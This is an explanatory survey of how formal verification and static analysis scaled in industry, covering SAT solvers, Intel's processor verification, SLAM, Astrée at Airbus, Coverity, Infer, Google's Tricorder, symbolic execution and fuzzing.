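Running the old solvers on the new computer solved 27 more problems than running them on the old one, and running new solvers on the old computer solved 41 more. Using both new solvers and the new computer solved 138 more, about twice the sum of the separate gains. One likely reason is that developers tune modern solvers for modern machines. For example, the winner of a 2019 solver competition solved 195 problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, where the other two new solvers each solved more. The exact split between hardware and algorithms also depends on the choice of problems, which had to be feasible for the old solvers and small enough for the old computer.

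The experiment also isolated the effect of clause learning, because the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written solvers in a uniform style both with and without it. On the 2019 computer, his basic solver without clause learning solved 4 problems, and his solver with it solved 98. When another program simplified the formulas first, they solved 45 and 104.

AI has since begun to improve the solvers. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) describes AI agents that repeatedly rewrote the code of five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. The resulting solvers outperformed the winners of the 2025 competition, although the agents had received feedback only on the 2024 problems.

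SAT is NP-complete, and every known algorithm still takes exponential time on some formulas. Solvers scaled because the formulas that engineers produce are usually much easier than these worst cases.

### Processors after the Pentium bug

In 1994 it emerged that Intel's Pentium processor gave wrong answers to some division problems. The processor used a lookup table to divide, and Intel said an error in a script had left out five entries. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) examined the chip's circuitry and found that 16 entries were missing because of a mathematical mistake in the table's definition, though only five could cause wrong answers. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million.

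Intel had been funding university research on decision diagrams since 1990. *Chips with Confidence* (O'Leary, 2016) reports that the company set up its own research group on formal verification in early 1995. By 1998 Intel had verified the Pentium Pro's whole floating-point unit, which does arithmetic on fractional numbers. It has used these methods in production since 1999, about 13 years after Bryant's 1986 paper.

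Testing could not have offered the same assurance, because an instruction that combines two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, and simulating a whole chip before manufacture is extremely slow. In *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues estimate that all the simulation a large server farm performed for the Core i7 amounted to no more than a few minutes of running time on the finished processor.

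Intel's main method was symbolic simulation. An ordinary simulator puts a 0 or a 1 on each input wire and calculates the outputs. A symbolic simulator puts a variable on each input wire and calculates a decision diagram for each output, so a single run covers every combination of inputs. The engineers then compared the result with the specification.

Intel relied on this method to verify the Core i7's execution cluster, which carries out the computations for more than 2,700 microinstructions, the small steps that make up a processor's instructions. The team still ran some basic tests early on, but it dropped the random testing that teams normally rely on most. Verification took about 20 person-years, the same as the 2009 seL4 proof, and the team was about the size of a normal testing team.

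Three bugs in the cluster reached the manufactured chip, the fewest of any cluster in the design. Tests of the full chip design had caught two more that verification missed. Kaivola and colleagues trace three of the five to incorrect specifications and the other two to verification work that was not finished in time.

The work was also far from fully automatic. To verify the control logic, engineers wrote an invariant with about 800 parts. O'Leary describes how Intel handled multiplication, whose diagrams grow too large. Engineers divided a multiplier into stages, checked each stage by symbolic simulation and then used a theorem prover to show that the stages together multiply correctly. The same strategy made CompCert's proof manageable.

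By 2016 Intel was formally verifying arithmetic and similar computations in virtually all of its processor and graphics designs, and AMD, IBM and Centaur used similar approaches. Intel's specifications and scripts had passed a million lines, and many of the proofs descended from work on the Pentium 4. O'Leary considers the effort of re-verifying a changed design more important than the effort of verifying it the first time.

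### SLAM and Windows device drivers

Software is harder to search exhaustively because a program may have infinitely many states. Ball, Cook and colleagues (2004), in *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier*, describe a Microsoft project, begun in 2000, to check automatically that C programs use external libraries correctly. Its main application was device drivers, which let Windows control hardware such as printers and network cards. One rule for drivers is that they must acquire and release a lock in strict alternation. Here is a simplified version of an example from *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*:

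```
if x > 0:
    acquire(lock)
copy_data()
if x > 0:
    release(lock)
```

SLAM first replaces the program with an abstraction that keeps its branches and procedure calls but tracks only whether the driver holds the lock. Since the abstraction doesn't track `x`, it allows either branch of each `if`. The model checker therefore finds an apparent error in which the program skips `acquire` and then runs `release`.

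SLAM next checks whether the real program could follow that path. It can't, because `x` would have to be at most 0 at the first test and above 0 at the second, and nothing changes `x` in between. The error is a false alarm, caused by the abstraction not tracking whether `x > 0`. SLAM adds a true-or-false variable for that condition and tries again. This time both tests give the same result, and the checker proves that the program obeys the rule. Later versions of SLAM reasoned about such conditions using Z3, an SMT solver, which extends SAT solving to formulas about numbers, arrays and other kinds of data.

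The technique is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. Clarke and colleagues developed it independently for hardware. The loop can run forever on some programs, but on large classes of drivers SLAM reached a definite answer more than 96% of the time.

Microsoft packaged SLAM with a set of rules as a tool called Static Driver Verifier. During the development of Windows 7, the tool found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers, even though developers ran it after all their other tools. Depending on the type of driver, 90% or 98% of the defects it reported were real. In another run, it checked 100 drivers against 80 rules in about 30 hours on an eight-core machine. The largest driver had about 30,000 lines of code.

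On the scale used here, the bugs are level 2 results. A successful check is a level 5 result, but only for one narrow rule, and only if the tool's simplified model of Windows allows everything the real system can do.

Microsoft has since stopped supporting the tool and left it out of the driver kit for the 24H2 version of Windows, according to the company's *Static Driver Verifier Concepts*. The tool's main replacement is CodeQL, which lets developers search code for faults by querying it like a database.

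### Where exhaustive checking works and where it fails

Model checking needs an accurate model of the system. Sifakis thinks this is probably why it succeeded early with hardware, since engineers can fairly easily generate an exact finite model from a chip's design. For a C program, they must first settle what the language's constructs mean and then abstract away much of the data. A neural network's parameters also describe it exactly, and researchers have applied solvers to some networks.

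Even an exact model of one component leaves out the component's environment. People had to write simplified versions of the Windows functions that drivers call for Static Driver Verifier to use. O'Leary reports that the effort of modelling a component's environment limits the use of formal methods more generally.

The property must also be small or easy to state. A rule about locks takes a few lines, and Microsoft could reuse it on thousands of drivers. Arithmetic has an exact mathematical definition, but O'Leary notes that for many other parts of a chip, the designers' intentions exist only in English text, tables and diagrams.

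Finally, the system needs structure that the algorithm can exploit. Sometimes a tool can find this structure automatically. For instance, two independent steps in different threads of a program lead to the same state in either order, so the checker can skip one order. In other cases, as with Intel's multipliers, people have to divide the problem themselves.

SLAM handled only sequential programs, and it could not handle programs with hundreds of thousands of lines. In practice it also failed to prove properties that depend on linked data structures in memory. Components of a large system can be checked separately, but each component's correctness usually depends on assumptions about the others. Sifakis warns that working out those assumptions can take as much work as checking the whole system at once. Researchers who wanted guarantees for larger programs turned to abstract interpretation,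 which gives up precision to avoid searching individual states.

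## Approximating a program's behaviour to prove the absence of errors

Patrick and Radhia Cousot published abstract interpretation, the mathematical theory of sound abstraction, in 1977. In 2003 an analyser built on it proved that 132,000 lines of Airbus flight-control software contained no run-time errors. Most of the work in between went into making the abstractions precise enough to be useful.

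### Concrete and abstract values

At each point in a program, a variable has a set of possible values across all runs. This set is its concrete value. An analyser usually can't compute the set exactly, so it works with an abstract value, such as an interval. Two maps connect them:

- The abstraction map α turns a set into the smallest interval that contains it, so α({1, 2, 5, 6}) = [1, 6].
- The concretisation map γ turns an interval back into a set. For whole numbers, γ([1, 6]) = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}.

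Applying α and then γ never loses a value, but it can add some, in this case 3 and 4. If the program next divides by *x* − 3, the analyser warns of a division by zero that cannot happen.

The analyser also needs an abstract version of each instruction. If *f* is the instruction's real effect on a set of values, the abstract version *f*♯ must satisfy

*f*(γ(*a*)) ⊆ γ(*f*♯(*a*))

for every interval *a*. In other words, the abstract result must include every value that the real instruction could produce. For `x = x + 1`, *f*♯ turns [1, 6] into [2, 7]. Where two branches of a program meet, the analyser takes the smallest interval that covers both. Since each step covers everything that can really happen, any sequence of steps does too. If no value in the resulting interval causes an error, no run of the program can cause it.

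### Widening

Loops are harder because the analyser doesn't know how many steps to take. The following loop never stops, as is normal in control software:

```
x = 0
while True:
    x = 0.5 * x + 10
```

The actual values are 0, 10, 15, 17.5 and so on, approaching 20. To bound them, the analyser needs an interval that contains the starting value and in which the loop body turns every value into another value in the interval. Such an interval is an invariant, like those in Hoare logic, but the analyser has to find it automatically.

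The obvious method is to start with [0, 0], apply the body, add any new values and repeat. This gives [0, 10], [0, 15], [0, 17.5] and so on. In exact arithmetic the process never ends, because each pass moves the upper bound half of the remaining distance to 20.

Widening forces the process to end. In its simplest form, it replaces any bound that is still growing with infinity. The first pass raises the upper bound from 0 to 10, so the interval becomes [0, ∞). The loop body can't produce a value outside this interval, so the analyser stops. The result is sound but has no finite upper bound, so the analyser raises a false alarm that *x* may exceed the largest number the computer can store.

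Blanchet and colleagues reduced this loss by making a growing bound stop at a series of thresholds on its way to infinity. With thresholds at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the analysis goes as follows:

| Pass | Interval at the start | After applying the body | After widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 0] | [0, 10] | [0, 10] |
| 2 | [0, 10] | [0, 15] | [0, 100] |
| 3 | [0, 100] | [0, 60] | no change needed |

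On the third pass the new interval fits inside the old one, which proves that *x* never exceeds 100. The bound is five times too high, but it easily rules out an overflow. Narrowing, which applies the loop body again without widening, tightens the bound to 60 and then to 40.

Intervals also lose precision because they describe each variable separately. If *x* is between 0 and 1, then *x* − 0.2*x* is between 0 and 0.8, but interval arithmetic gives −0.2 to 1 because it treats the two occurrences of *x* as unrelated.

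### False alarms in general-purpose analysers

These losses add up in a large program because one inflated range feeds into many later calculations. *Why does ASTRÉE scale up?* (Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, 2009) reports that the first industrial analysers could produce thousands of false alarms on programs of a few hundred thousand lines. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* states that general-purpose tools typically raise false alarms on 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations.

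According to Kastner (2010), users often fixed only the errors that the analyser was certain about, because checking all the other warnings took too long. They therefore never obtained a proof that no errors remained, which was the main reason to use a sound tool.

A general-purpose analyser can rely only on facts that hold for every program in the language. Patrick Cousot claimed that an analyser designed for one class of programs could be both more precise and faster. Airbus had a use for such a tool. According to Mauborgne's *ASTRÉE*, the company had no formal specifications, could not hire highly educated experts to do the checking and could not investigate many false alarms. A team at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began developing Astrée in late 2001.

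### Fitting Astrée to flight-control programs

Astrée was designed to analyse programs that read sensors, compute outputs, send them to the aircraft's controls, wait for the next clock tick and start again. Engineers specify most of this behaviour in diagrams, and a generator turns the diagrams into C code. The code uses pointers only to pass variables to functions. It also avoids recursion and dynamic memory allocation, so Astrée can list every variable in advance and analyse each function call as if the function's code stood in place of the call.

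The programs were still difficult to analyse. The main one had about 10,000 global variables, and a single large loop connected nearly all of them, so the team could not analyse parts of the program in isolation.

The team began with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could assume that nearly every alarm was false. They traced alarms back to the point where the analysis had lost information and improved the analyser there. One improvement often removed dozens or even hundreds of alarms. Interpretability researchers have no comparable reference for a large language model, because nobody knows in advance what a correct explanation of it would contain.

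Sometimes intervals could not express the missing fact. The team then added an abstract domain, which is a new kind of abstract value with its own rules for each instruction. One of the first dealt with counters. Interval analysis cannot rule out overflow in a counter that can rise on every pass. But these counters rise at most once per clock tick, and flight time is limited. Astrée tracks each counter relative to the clock, and the user supplies a maximum number of ticks. A typical limit is 3.6 million, or ten hours at 100 ticks a second.

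Another domain, octagons, records limits on the sum or difference of two variables. *The ASTRÉE Analyzer* (Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a routine whose output follows an input between −128 and 128 but can change by at most 16 per step. Intervals cannot bound the output because they lose the link between the old output and the size of the next change. With octagons, Astrée finds a bound of 261, about twice the input's limit. Analysis time with octagons grows with the cube of the number of variables, so Astrée applies them only to small groups of variables that the code uses together. In the main program it formed 2,600 groups, averaging four variables each. Only 400 of them improved the result, so later runs could skip the rest.

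A third domain links true-or-false variables to numbers. A program might set `b` to record whether `x` is zero and, much later, divide by `x` only if `b` is false. Astrée stores such links in decision trees, which can double in size with each true-or-false variable added. Its developers found that limiting each group to three of these variables kept the analysis fast and precise.

### Digital filters and ellipses

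Control programs smooth their signals with digital filters. As Feret, in *Static Analysis of Digital Filters*, explains, a filter computes each output from a fixed number of recent outputs and inputs. Suppose *x* and *y* are the last two outputs, *t* is an input term between −1 and 1, and the next output is

*x*′ = 1.5*x* − 0.7*y* + *t*

If the analyser records only that *x* and *y* are between −*M* and *M*, the next output could be as large as 1.5*M* + 0.7*M* + 1, or 2.2*M* + 1. This is always more than *M*, so no finite interval is an invariant, and widening extends the interval to infinity.

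The real outputs stay small. To prove it, consider the quantity

*Q* = *x*² − 1.5*xy* + 0.7*y*²

When *t* is zero, replacing the pair (*x*, *y*) with (*x*′, *x*) multiplies *Q* by exactly 0.7. The input can push *Q* up again, but a formula from Blanchet and colleagues shows that once *Q* is at most about 37.5, it stays there. The points that satisfy this condition form an ellipse, and *x* is always between −14 and 14 inside it. (Astrée also allows for rounding errors, which this calculation leaves out.)

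The team found this invariant by reading the code and doing the algebra. Cousot and colleagues argued in 2005 that two obvious shortcuts would have failed. A user could supply the correct bounds for every filter, but the interval domain could not confirm them because the loop body appears to break them. Refinement from counterexamples, as in SLAM, would have to derive the ellipse from individual failures.

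### Alarm counts and running times

Blanchet and colleagues started from a version of Astrée that used intervals and the clock domain and raised 1,200 false alarms on the 132,000-line program. They reduced these to 11, or to 3 on some versions of the program, by adding several new domains and changing widening and other parts of the analyser.

Feret (2005) measured the filter domains separately on three programs. The simplified domains track invariants such as the ellipse, and the expanded ones also follow the most recent inputs in detail. Each cell gives the number of false alarms and the running time.

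| Lines of C | No filter domains | Simplified | Expanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | 574 (1 h 2 min) | 3 (53 min) | 0 (47 min) |
| 216,000 | 207 (8 h 23 min) | 0 (6 h 25 min) | 0 (4 h 8 min) |
| 379,000 | 790 (11 h 34 min) | 0 (30 h 26 min) | 0 (10 h 14 min) |

The expanded domains removed every false alarm and shortened the analysis of all three programs. Each pass took longer, but the analysis needed far fewer passes to find an invariant (37 instead of 72 on the smallest program). Added precision doesn't always save time, however. The simplified domains nearly tripled the running time on the largest program.

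In other measurements from 2005, Astrée analysed 70,000 lines in 46 minutes and 400,000 lines in 11 hours and 48 minutes, with no false alarms on either program. The larger program had under 6 times as much code but took about 15 times as long, because the time per pass grew roughly in proportion to the code and the number of passes rose from 32 to 88. By 2009 Astrée could handle programs of up to a million lines in this family.

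It took careful engineering to keep the time for each pass proportional to the size of the program. A simple analyser compares the ranges of all the variables wherever two branches meet. The numbers of variables and meeting points both grow with the size of the program, so the work grows with the square of that size. Astrée stores the ranges in trees that share their unchanged parts and compares only the parts that differ. This made the analysis of a 10,000-line program seven times faster.

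For the main loop of the 132,000-line program, Astrée found an invariant with about 82,000 separate conditions. The seL4 team proved about 80 invariants on its executable specification, though these were much richer statements. Astrée could produce so many conditions because its developers designed kinds of invariants and the tool filled in the details for each program. In 2009, Cousot and colleagues estimated that developing Astrée had taken four to five people about seven years, or roughly 30 person-years. That exceeds the 20 person-years for the first seL4 proof, but the developers could reuse Astrée on other programs in the same family.

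### Use at Airbus

In November 2003, Astrée proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, a 132,000-line program, was free of run-time errors. The analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC. Airbus then applied Astrée to the control software of the A380 before its first flight in April 2005. AbsInt, the company that has sold Astrée since 2009, reports that the tool also proved the absence of run-time errors in a C version of the docking software for a European cargo spacecraft.

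*Astrée*, a paper by two Airbus engineers, Delmas and Souyris, describes the work behind such a result. Their program had about 200,000 lines, and each run took about six hours. The first run produced 467 alarms. Many came from a routine where the analysis overestimated the range of values by a factor of about 200. None of Astrée's settings could correct this, so the engineers sent a small example to the tool's developers, who added an option to widen less often. That left 327 alarms.

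The next group of alarms came from a routine that divides by the difference between neighbouring entries in a table. Astrée had merged all the positions in the table, so it could not rule out a difference of zero. The engineers marked the code so that Astrée would analyse each position separately, and the number of alarms fell to 11. At least one of these pointed to a real fault. The program checked two hardware readings before dividing by their sum, but the readings could change between the check and the division. The engineers eventually reached zero alarms.

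They had to investigate every alarm because Astrée assumes that a run stops at the first error. After a warning about an array index, for example, it analyses only the runs in which the index was valid. If a user wrongly dismisses the warning, the guarantee no longer covers what happens afterwards.

Delmas and Souyris conclude that engineers without expertise in program analysis can reach zero false alarms, but their account includes repairs that only the developers could make. The proof also depends on information from the engineers, who supplied the range of every input, rewrote or removed some assembly code, and replaced the sine function with a stand-in that could return any value from −1 to 1.

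### Programs outside the family

Ordinary software uses many features that flight-control code avoids. In 2009 Cousot and colleagues wrote that Astrée was not designed to support features such as recursion, dynamic memory allocation, concurrency and very complicated data structures. Astrée rejects some unsupported code outright. Cousot and colleagues expected it to remain sound on other programs outside the family it was designed for, but probably to become imprecise, which would bring back the false alarms that had made general-purpose tools impractical.

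This limit is partly theoretical. For any finite set of programs, some abstraction can prove a given property wherever it holds, without false alarms, but no single abstraction can do so for all programs. Finding a good one for a new family takes skill. Delmas and Souyris tried Astrée on a second avionics program, which mostly reformatted data and lay at the edge of the family. Astrée raised few false alarms, but the developers again had to make a change because of one of them.

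Concurrent programs, in which several tasks run at once and share memory, proved much harder to analyse. Airbus provided an example with 1.6 million lines, and the French team built an extension, AstréeA, to handle it. ANR's *INS*, a project description from France's research funding agency, reports that after four years the prototype could analyse the whole program but raised many alarms. Miné and Delmas later reported few false alarms across several case studies of concurrent Airbus software. *AstréeA* suggests that the method can extend to other families of applications if researchers develop new abstractions for them.

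Even within the original family, Delmas and Souyris warned that any change to a program might make the analysis too imprecise to use until the supplier adapted the tool. They therefore expected each customer to need a close relationship with the tool's developers. An aircraft manufacturer can justify that expense for software that changes slowly and must not fail, but few software companies could.

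## Finding bugs in very large codebases without guarantees

Most companies write many kinds of program and can tolerate some bugs, so they needed proofs less than Airbus did. Coverity, a commercial tool that grew out of research at Stanford University, aimed to find as many serious bugs as possible in millions of lines of unfamiliar code. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) explains that Coverity's developers deliberately gave up soundness. The tool could then skip anything that was too hard to analyse or caused too many false alarms, including entire files. By December 2009, Coverity had about 700 customers, with more than a billion lines of code between them.

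### Inferring rules from the code

A tool can only check code against rules it has. Large programs follow many conventions, such as which function to call before which, and programmers rarely write them down. *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (Engler, Chen and colleagues, 2001), the research behind Coverity, extracted the rules from the code by looking for inconsistencies in it.

Many of their examples involve pointers, which are variables that hold memory addresses. A null pointer holds no valid address, and following one usually crashes the program. Here is a simplified version of an error they found in a Linux driver:

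```
if card == null:
    print("error on card", card.number)
```

The first line makes sense only if `card` can be null, but the second follows the pointer to look up the card's number, which makes sense only if `card` is not null. One of the two lines must be wrong, and the checker can report the contradiction without a specification. Here, the kernel would crash while trying to print an error message. Three checkers for contradictory or redundant tests of this kind found 205 bugs in one version of Linux, with 40 false alarms.

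Other rules are a matter of probability. If programmers follow a call to one function with a call to another in 999 of 1,000 places, the pairing is probably a rule and the exception is probably a bug. Engler and colleagues ranked such exceptions with the statistic

*z* = (*e*/*n* − 0.9) / √(0.9 × 0.1 / *n*)

where *n* is the number of places where the supposed rule applies and *e* is the number where the code obeys it. A rule that holds in 999 of 1,000 places scores 10.4, one that holds in 99 of 100 scores 3, and one that holds in 9 of 10 scores 0. People read the list from the top and stop when false alarms become too common.

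One checker used this ranking to find functions whose results programmers nearly always test for failure, and then looked for places where they had forgotten the test. It found 195 errors in the operating systems Linux and OpenBSD, with 37 false alarms. Of these errors, 116 involved functions that the researchers had not known could fail.

The method scaled well because a checker of 50 to 200 lines could extract rules from any amount of code, whereas a handwritten specification grows with the program. But the method depends on programmers usually being right. If they make the same mistake everywhere, the code contains no contradiction for the tool to find.

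### What happened when companies used Coverity

Coverity's tool had to parse customers' code before it could check it, and this proved surprisingly hard. Compilers accept many constructs that the C standard forbids, and programmers use whatever their compiler accepts. At a large networking company, a key shared file declared a function with two parameters of the same name. The company's compiler allowed this, but Coverity's tool rejected it and so could not check the code that relied on that file. Coverity kept a full-time team of engineers working on such incompatibilities and sometimes bought obsolete compilers on eBay.

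Most customers wanted the analysis to finish overnight. Bessey and colleagues estimated that this required analyzing at least 1,400 lines a minute, or about a million lines in 12 hours.

Bessey and colleagues also found that false-alarm rates above 30% easily caused problems, and they aimed for less than 20% in established checks. If a fraction *f* of the reports are false, a developer must read 1/(1 − *f*) reports on average to find one real bug, which is 1.25 reports at 20% and 1.43 at 30%. The extra reading cannot explain why 30% was so much worse. They blamed a loss of trust. Users who had seen several false alarms began to dismiss complicated but correct reports as false, which lowered their trust further.

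Some users dismissed correct reports from the start. One programmer wrongly insisted that C allows a program to write one element past the end of an array. Users tended to label any report they did not understand as false, so Coverity dropped some of its more sophisticated checks. For years it did not report concurrency errors, which were fairly easy to find but hard to explain. Coverity could still use advanced analysis to suppress false alarms, because users did not need to understand that analysis.

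Even improvements to the tool could upset customers. One company had fixed about 1,200 of 2,400 reported errors when a new version of Coverity raised the total to 3,600, which infuriated the manager responsible. Coverity therefore tried to change less than 5% of its reports with each release. This limit ruled out randomised methods, although they would have solved several technical problems.

These thresholds are rules of thumb from one company's sales and support work, and nobody tested them in a controlled experiment. Google later independently set stricter limits.

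### Infer and compositional analysis

Many bugs involve several procedures, which are named blocks of code that other code can call. In *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues (2019) found that more than half of the fixes they examined for null pointers, data races and security faults were for bugs that spanned more than one procedure.

Tracing every path through every call quickly becomes impossible. Suppose a program runs 100 procedures one after another, each with 10 two-way branches and no loops. Its 1,000 branches allow up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ paths, a number with 302 digits. If each procedure is analyzed separately, there are at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, paths per procedure, or 102,400 in total. Doubling the number of procedures would double that total but square the maximum number of paths through the whole program.

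Compositional analysis takes advantage of this difference. It analyses each procedure once, writes a summary of what the procedure requires and does, and uses that summary wherever other code calls the procedure. The summary has to be short, because if it kept all 1,024 cases separate, the analysis would have to consider each of them at every call and the paths would multiply again. The method also relies on programmers having already divided the code into procedures, and it is unclear whether neural networks have comparable parts.

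Facebook's analyser Infer builds its summaries with separation logic, an extension of Hoare logic for programs that use pointers. Specifications in separation logic describe which memory each piece of code uses, which limits the kind of trouble that stray pointers caused in the seL4 proof. The formula *x* ↦ 3 describes a single memory cell at address *x* that contains 3, and *P* ∗ *Q* describes memory that divides into two separate parts, one satisfying *P* and the other *Q*.

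The frame rule says that if

{*P*} *C* {*Q*}

holds, then

{*P* ∗ *R*} *C* {*Q* ∗ *R*}

also holds, as long as *C* does not change any variable mentioned in *R*. For example, an instruction that stores 0 at *x* turns *x* ↦ 3 into *x* ↦ 0. By the frame rule, it also turns *x* ↦ 3 ∗ *y* ↦ 5 into *x* ↦ 0 ∗ *y* ↦ 5. A summary of the instruction therefore needs to mention only *x*, however much other memory the program has.

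Programmers rarely write down what their procedures require, so Infer has to work out the preconditions itself. Its method is called bi-abduction. At each step, Infer compares what it knows about memory with what the next instruction requires, and solves

known ∗ missing ⊢ required ∗ left over

where ⊢ means "implies". Consider a procedure `clear(x, y)` that stores 0 at *x* and then at *y*, and write *x* ↦ – for a cell with any content.

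1. Infer starts with no knowledge of memory. The first instruction requires *x* ↦ –, so Infer adds this to the precondition. After the instruction, it knows *x* ↦ 0.
2. The second instruction requires *y* ↦ –. What Infer knows about *x* does not supply this, so *y* ↦ – is missing and *x* ↦ 0 is left over. Infer adds *y* ↦ – to the precondition and carries *x* ↦ 0 forward.

The resulting summary is

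{*x* ↦ – ∗ *y* ↦ –} clear(*x*, *y*) {*x* ↦ 0 ∗ *y* ↦ 0}

A caller that passes a null pointer as *y* violates the precondition, and Infer can report the error without examining `clear` again. The procedure would also work if *x* and *y* were the same address, but the summary leaves that case out, so the precondition is stricter than necessary.

Infer found a longer chain of this kind in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. One procedure could return null because of something several calls further down. Infer's summary of that procedure listed null as a possible result, which exposed a caller that used the result without checking for null. The full explanation of the error had 61 steps. Facebook's team reported 15 bugs to OpenSSL, including this one, and all were fixed.

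Because the summaries are separate, changing one procedure does not require reanalysing the whole program. Infer took about 15 minutes on average to check a proposed change, while a full analysis of an app could take more than an hour. A second Facebook tool, Zoncolan, applied compositional analysis to security. It tracks whether data from an untrusted user can reach a sensitive operation, such as deleting an account. It analysed more than 100 million lines of code in under 30 minutes on a 24-core server.

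Infer took several years to get from research to large-scale use. According to a case study for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, the underlying research dates from 2005 to 2011. Two of the researchers founded a company to sell the tool in 2009, and Facebook bought it in 2013.

### Reporting bugs during code review

Facebook first ran Infer every night on its whole Android app. The Infer team picked 20 to 30 of the reported issues and assigned them to suitable developers, who fixed almost none of them. The team then had Infer comment on each proposed change during code review, when other developers read new code before it joins the main codebase. Developers then fixed over 70% of the reported issues, although the analysis and its false-alarm rate had not changed.

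Facebook's developers explained that a report about old code interrupted their current work and often concerned code they had not written. During review, they were already thinking about the code and had usually just written it.

This was not a controlled comparison, and the bugs may also have differed. Old code has already survived testing and use, so its remaining bugs may matter less. A survey at Google supports this explanation. Developers considered 74% of the issues found when they compiled new code to be real problems, compared with 21% of those found in code already in the codebase (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018, *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*).

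Google had also failed with reports delivered outside developers' normal work. In 2006 it began nightly runs of FindBugs, a tool that looks for common mistakes in Java programs, and listed the results on a web page that few engineers visited. In 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week on the tool's warnings. They reviewed 3,954 and filed bug reports for 1,746, but fixed only 640. In a third attempt, Google added the warnings to code review, but users stopped trusting the tool because of its false alarms, and Google dropped it in 2011.

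Google's next platform, Tricorder, had four rules for any check that appears in code review:

- Any engineer can understand the report.
- The report explains how to fix the issue, and the fix is fairly easy.
- Fewer than 10% of the reports are "effective false positives".
- The issue could have a significant effect on the quality of the code.

An effective false positive is a report that the developer does not act on, even if the report is correct. A mistaken report that still leads to an improvement does not count as one. About once a week, an engineer complained that one check was wrong, though it was right every time. The complaints stopped when the team reworded the check's message.

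Each Tricorder report has a "Not useful" button, and reviewers can also click "Please fix". If a check's "Not useful" clicks exceed 10% of its "Please fix" clicks, the Tricorder team switches the check off until its author improves it. In January 2018, Tricorder received more than 5,000 "Please fix" clicks and about 250 "Not useful" clicks a day. Google has stricter rules for checks that stop code from compiling. They must have no effective false positives, and the team fixes every existing case in the codebase before enabling them.

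### Symbolic execution and fuzzing

Another way to find bugs is fuzzing, which runs the program on a large number of inputs. The simplest form makes random changes to valid inputs and checks for crashes. *SAGE* (Godefroid, Levin and Molnar, 2012) describes it as one of the two main methods hackers used to find security flaws.

Random changes are unlikely to trigger an error that depends on one exact value. Molnar's example in *Whitebox Fuzzing* is a program that adds 3 to a 32-bit number *x* and fails if the result is 13. A randomly chosen *x* has a one in 2³² (about 4.3 billion) chance of causing the failure.

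Symbolic execution, which James King described in 1976, calculates the value instead. The tool runs the program with a symbol in place of the input and records the conditions under which the program takes each path. Molnar's version first runs the program on an ordinary value, say 5, and records that the run depended on *x* + 3 ≠ 13. It then reverses this condition and uses a solver to find a value with *x* + 3 = 13. The solver returns 10, and the next run, which uses that value, fails.

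Cadar, Dunbar and Engler (2008) showed in *KLEE* that this approach could work on hundreds of real programs. Their tool follows both sides of a branch whenever both are possible. At each dangerous operation, such as a division, it uses the solver to check whether any input on that path could cause an error. They ran KLEE on 452 programs totaling more than 430,000 lines of code and found 56 serious bugs. Three had gone unnoticed for over 15 years in a set of basic Unix tools that millions of people use.

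KLEE produces an input for each bug it reports, and developers can run the original program on that input to check the failure. False alarms are therefore rare, although faults in KLEE or in its model of the operating system did cause some. The main limit is the number of paths through a program. With 1 GB of memory, KLEE was at one point tracking 95,982 unfinished paths through a single small program. KLEE spent most of its running time solving conditions, so it benefited directly from better solvers.

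Microsoft's SAGE used the same idea on Windows programs that read files. *Billions and Billions of Constraints* (Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar) reports that SAGE found a third of the bugs that file fuzzing revealed during the development of Windows 7. Between 2007 and 2013, SAGE used over 500 machine-years of computing on hundreds of large applications.

Most modern fuzzers avoid the computation a solver requires. They record which parts of the program each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach something new, and modify those to make more inputs. Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016 to do this continuously for open-source software. After five months, Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that it had found more than 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, running 10 trillion test inputs a day. If that rate had held throughout, each bug would have taken about 1.5 trillion inputs on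 average. Google's project page, *OSS-Fuzz*, lists over 50,000 bugs and 13,000 vulnerabilities across 1,000 projects by May 2025.

Years of fuzzing can miss serious errors. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a media library that OSS-Fuzz had been testing for seven years. The tests reached only about 19% of its code because GStreamer had just two of the small programs that feed inputs to parts of a library. People have to write these programs for each part.

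A fuzzer can also miss bugs even when it reaches all the code. In another of GitHub's examples, a function divides by a number that is zero only when one field of a web request equals 4,312. A fuzzer ran the function 1,910 times without trying that value. Symbolic execution is well suited to this case because it would use the solver to find an input that makes the divisor zero.

### Adoption and the cost of a report

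Far more projects use these tools than use full verification. OSS-Fuzz alone covers more than 1,000 projects, while Huang and colleagues found 65 candidates for their survey. The most widely used software analysis tools are therefore at level 2 (findings that people act on).

RacerD's developers had planned a tool that would prove the absence of data races, and they expected to need another year. Then Facebook's Android engineers asked for help with moving the News Feed from one thread to several. The engineers could not wait, so the team gave up the proof and built a faster, unsound tool. In the year to March 2018, developers fixed more than 2,500 of the races it reported, about half of the total.

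Peter O'Hearn, one of Infer's developers, calls the general approach "pay as you go" verification. In *Formal Methods at Scale*, he contrasts it with projects where people must write many specifications and complete their proofs before they see any benefit.

Facebook needed more powerful analysis to find bugs that spanned several procedures, while Google, which had two billion lines of code in 2018, relied mostly on simple checks. Sadowski and colleagues judged that a more advanced system would cost too much to build while many useful simple checks remained to be written. But how well a tool fitted into developers' work mattered as much as the strength of its analysis. Both companies found that developers ignored even accurate reports if they arrived at the wrong time or took too much effort to deal with.

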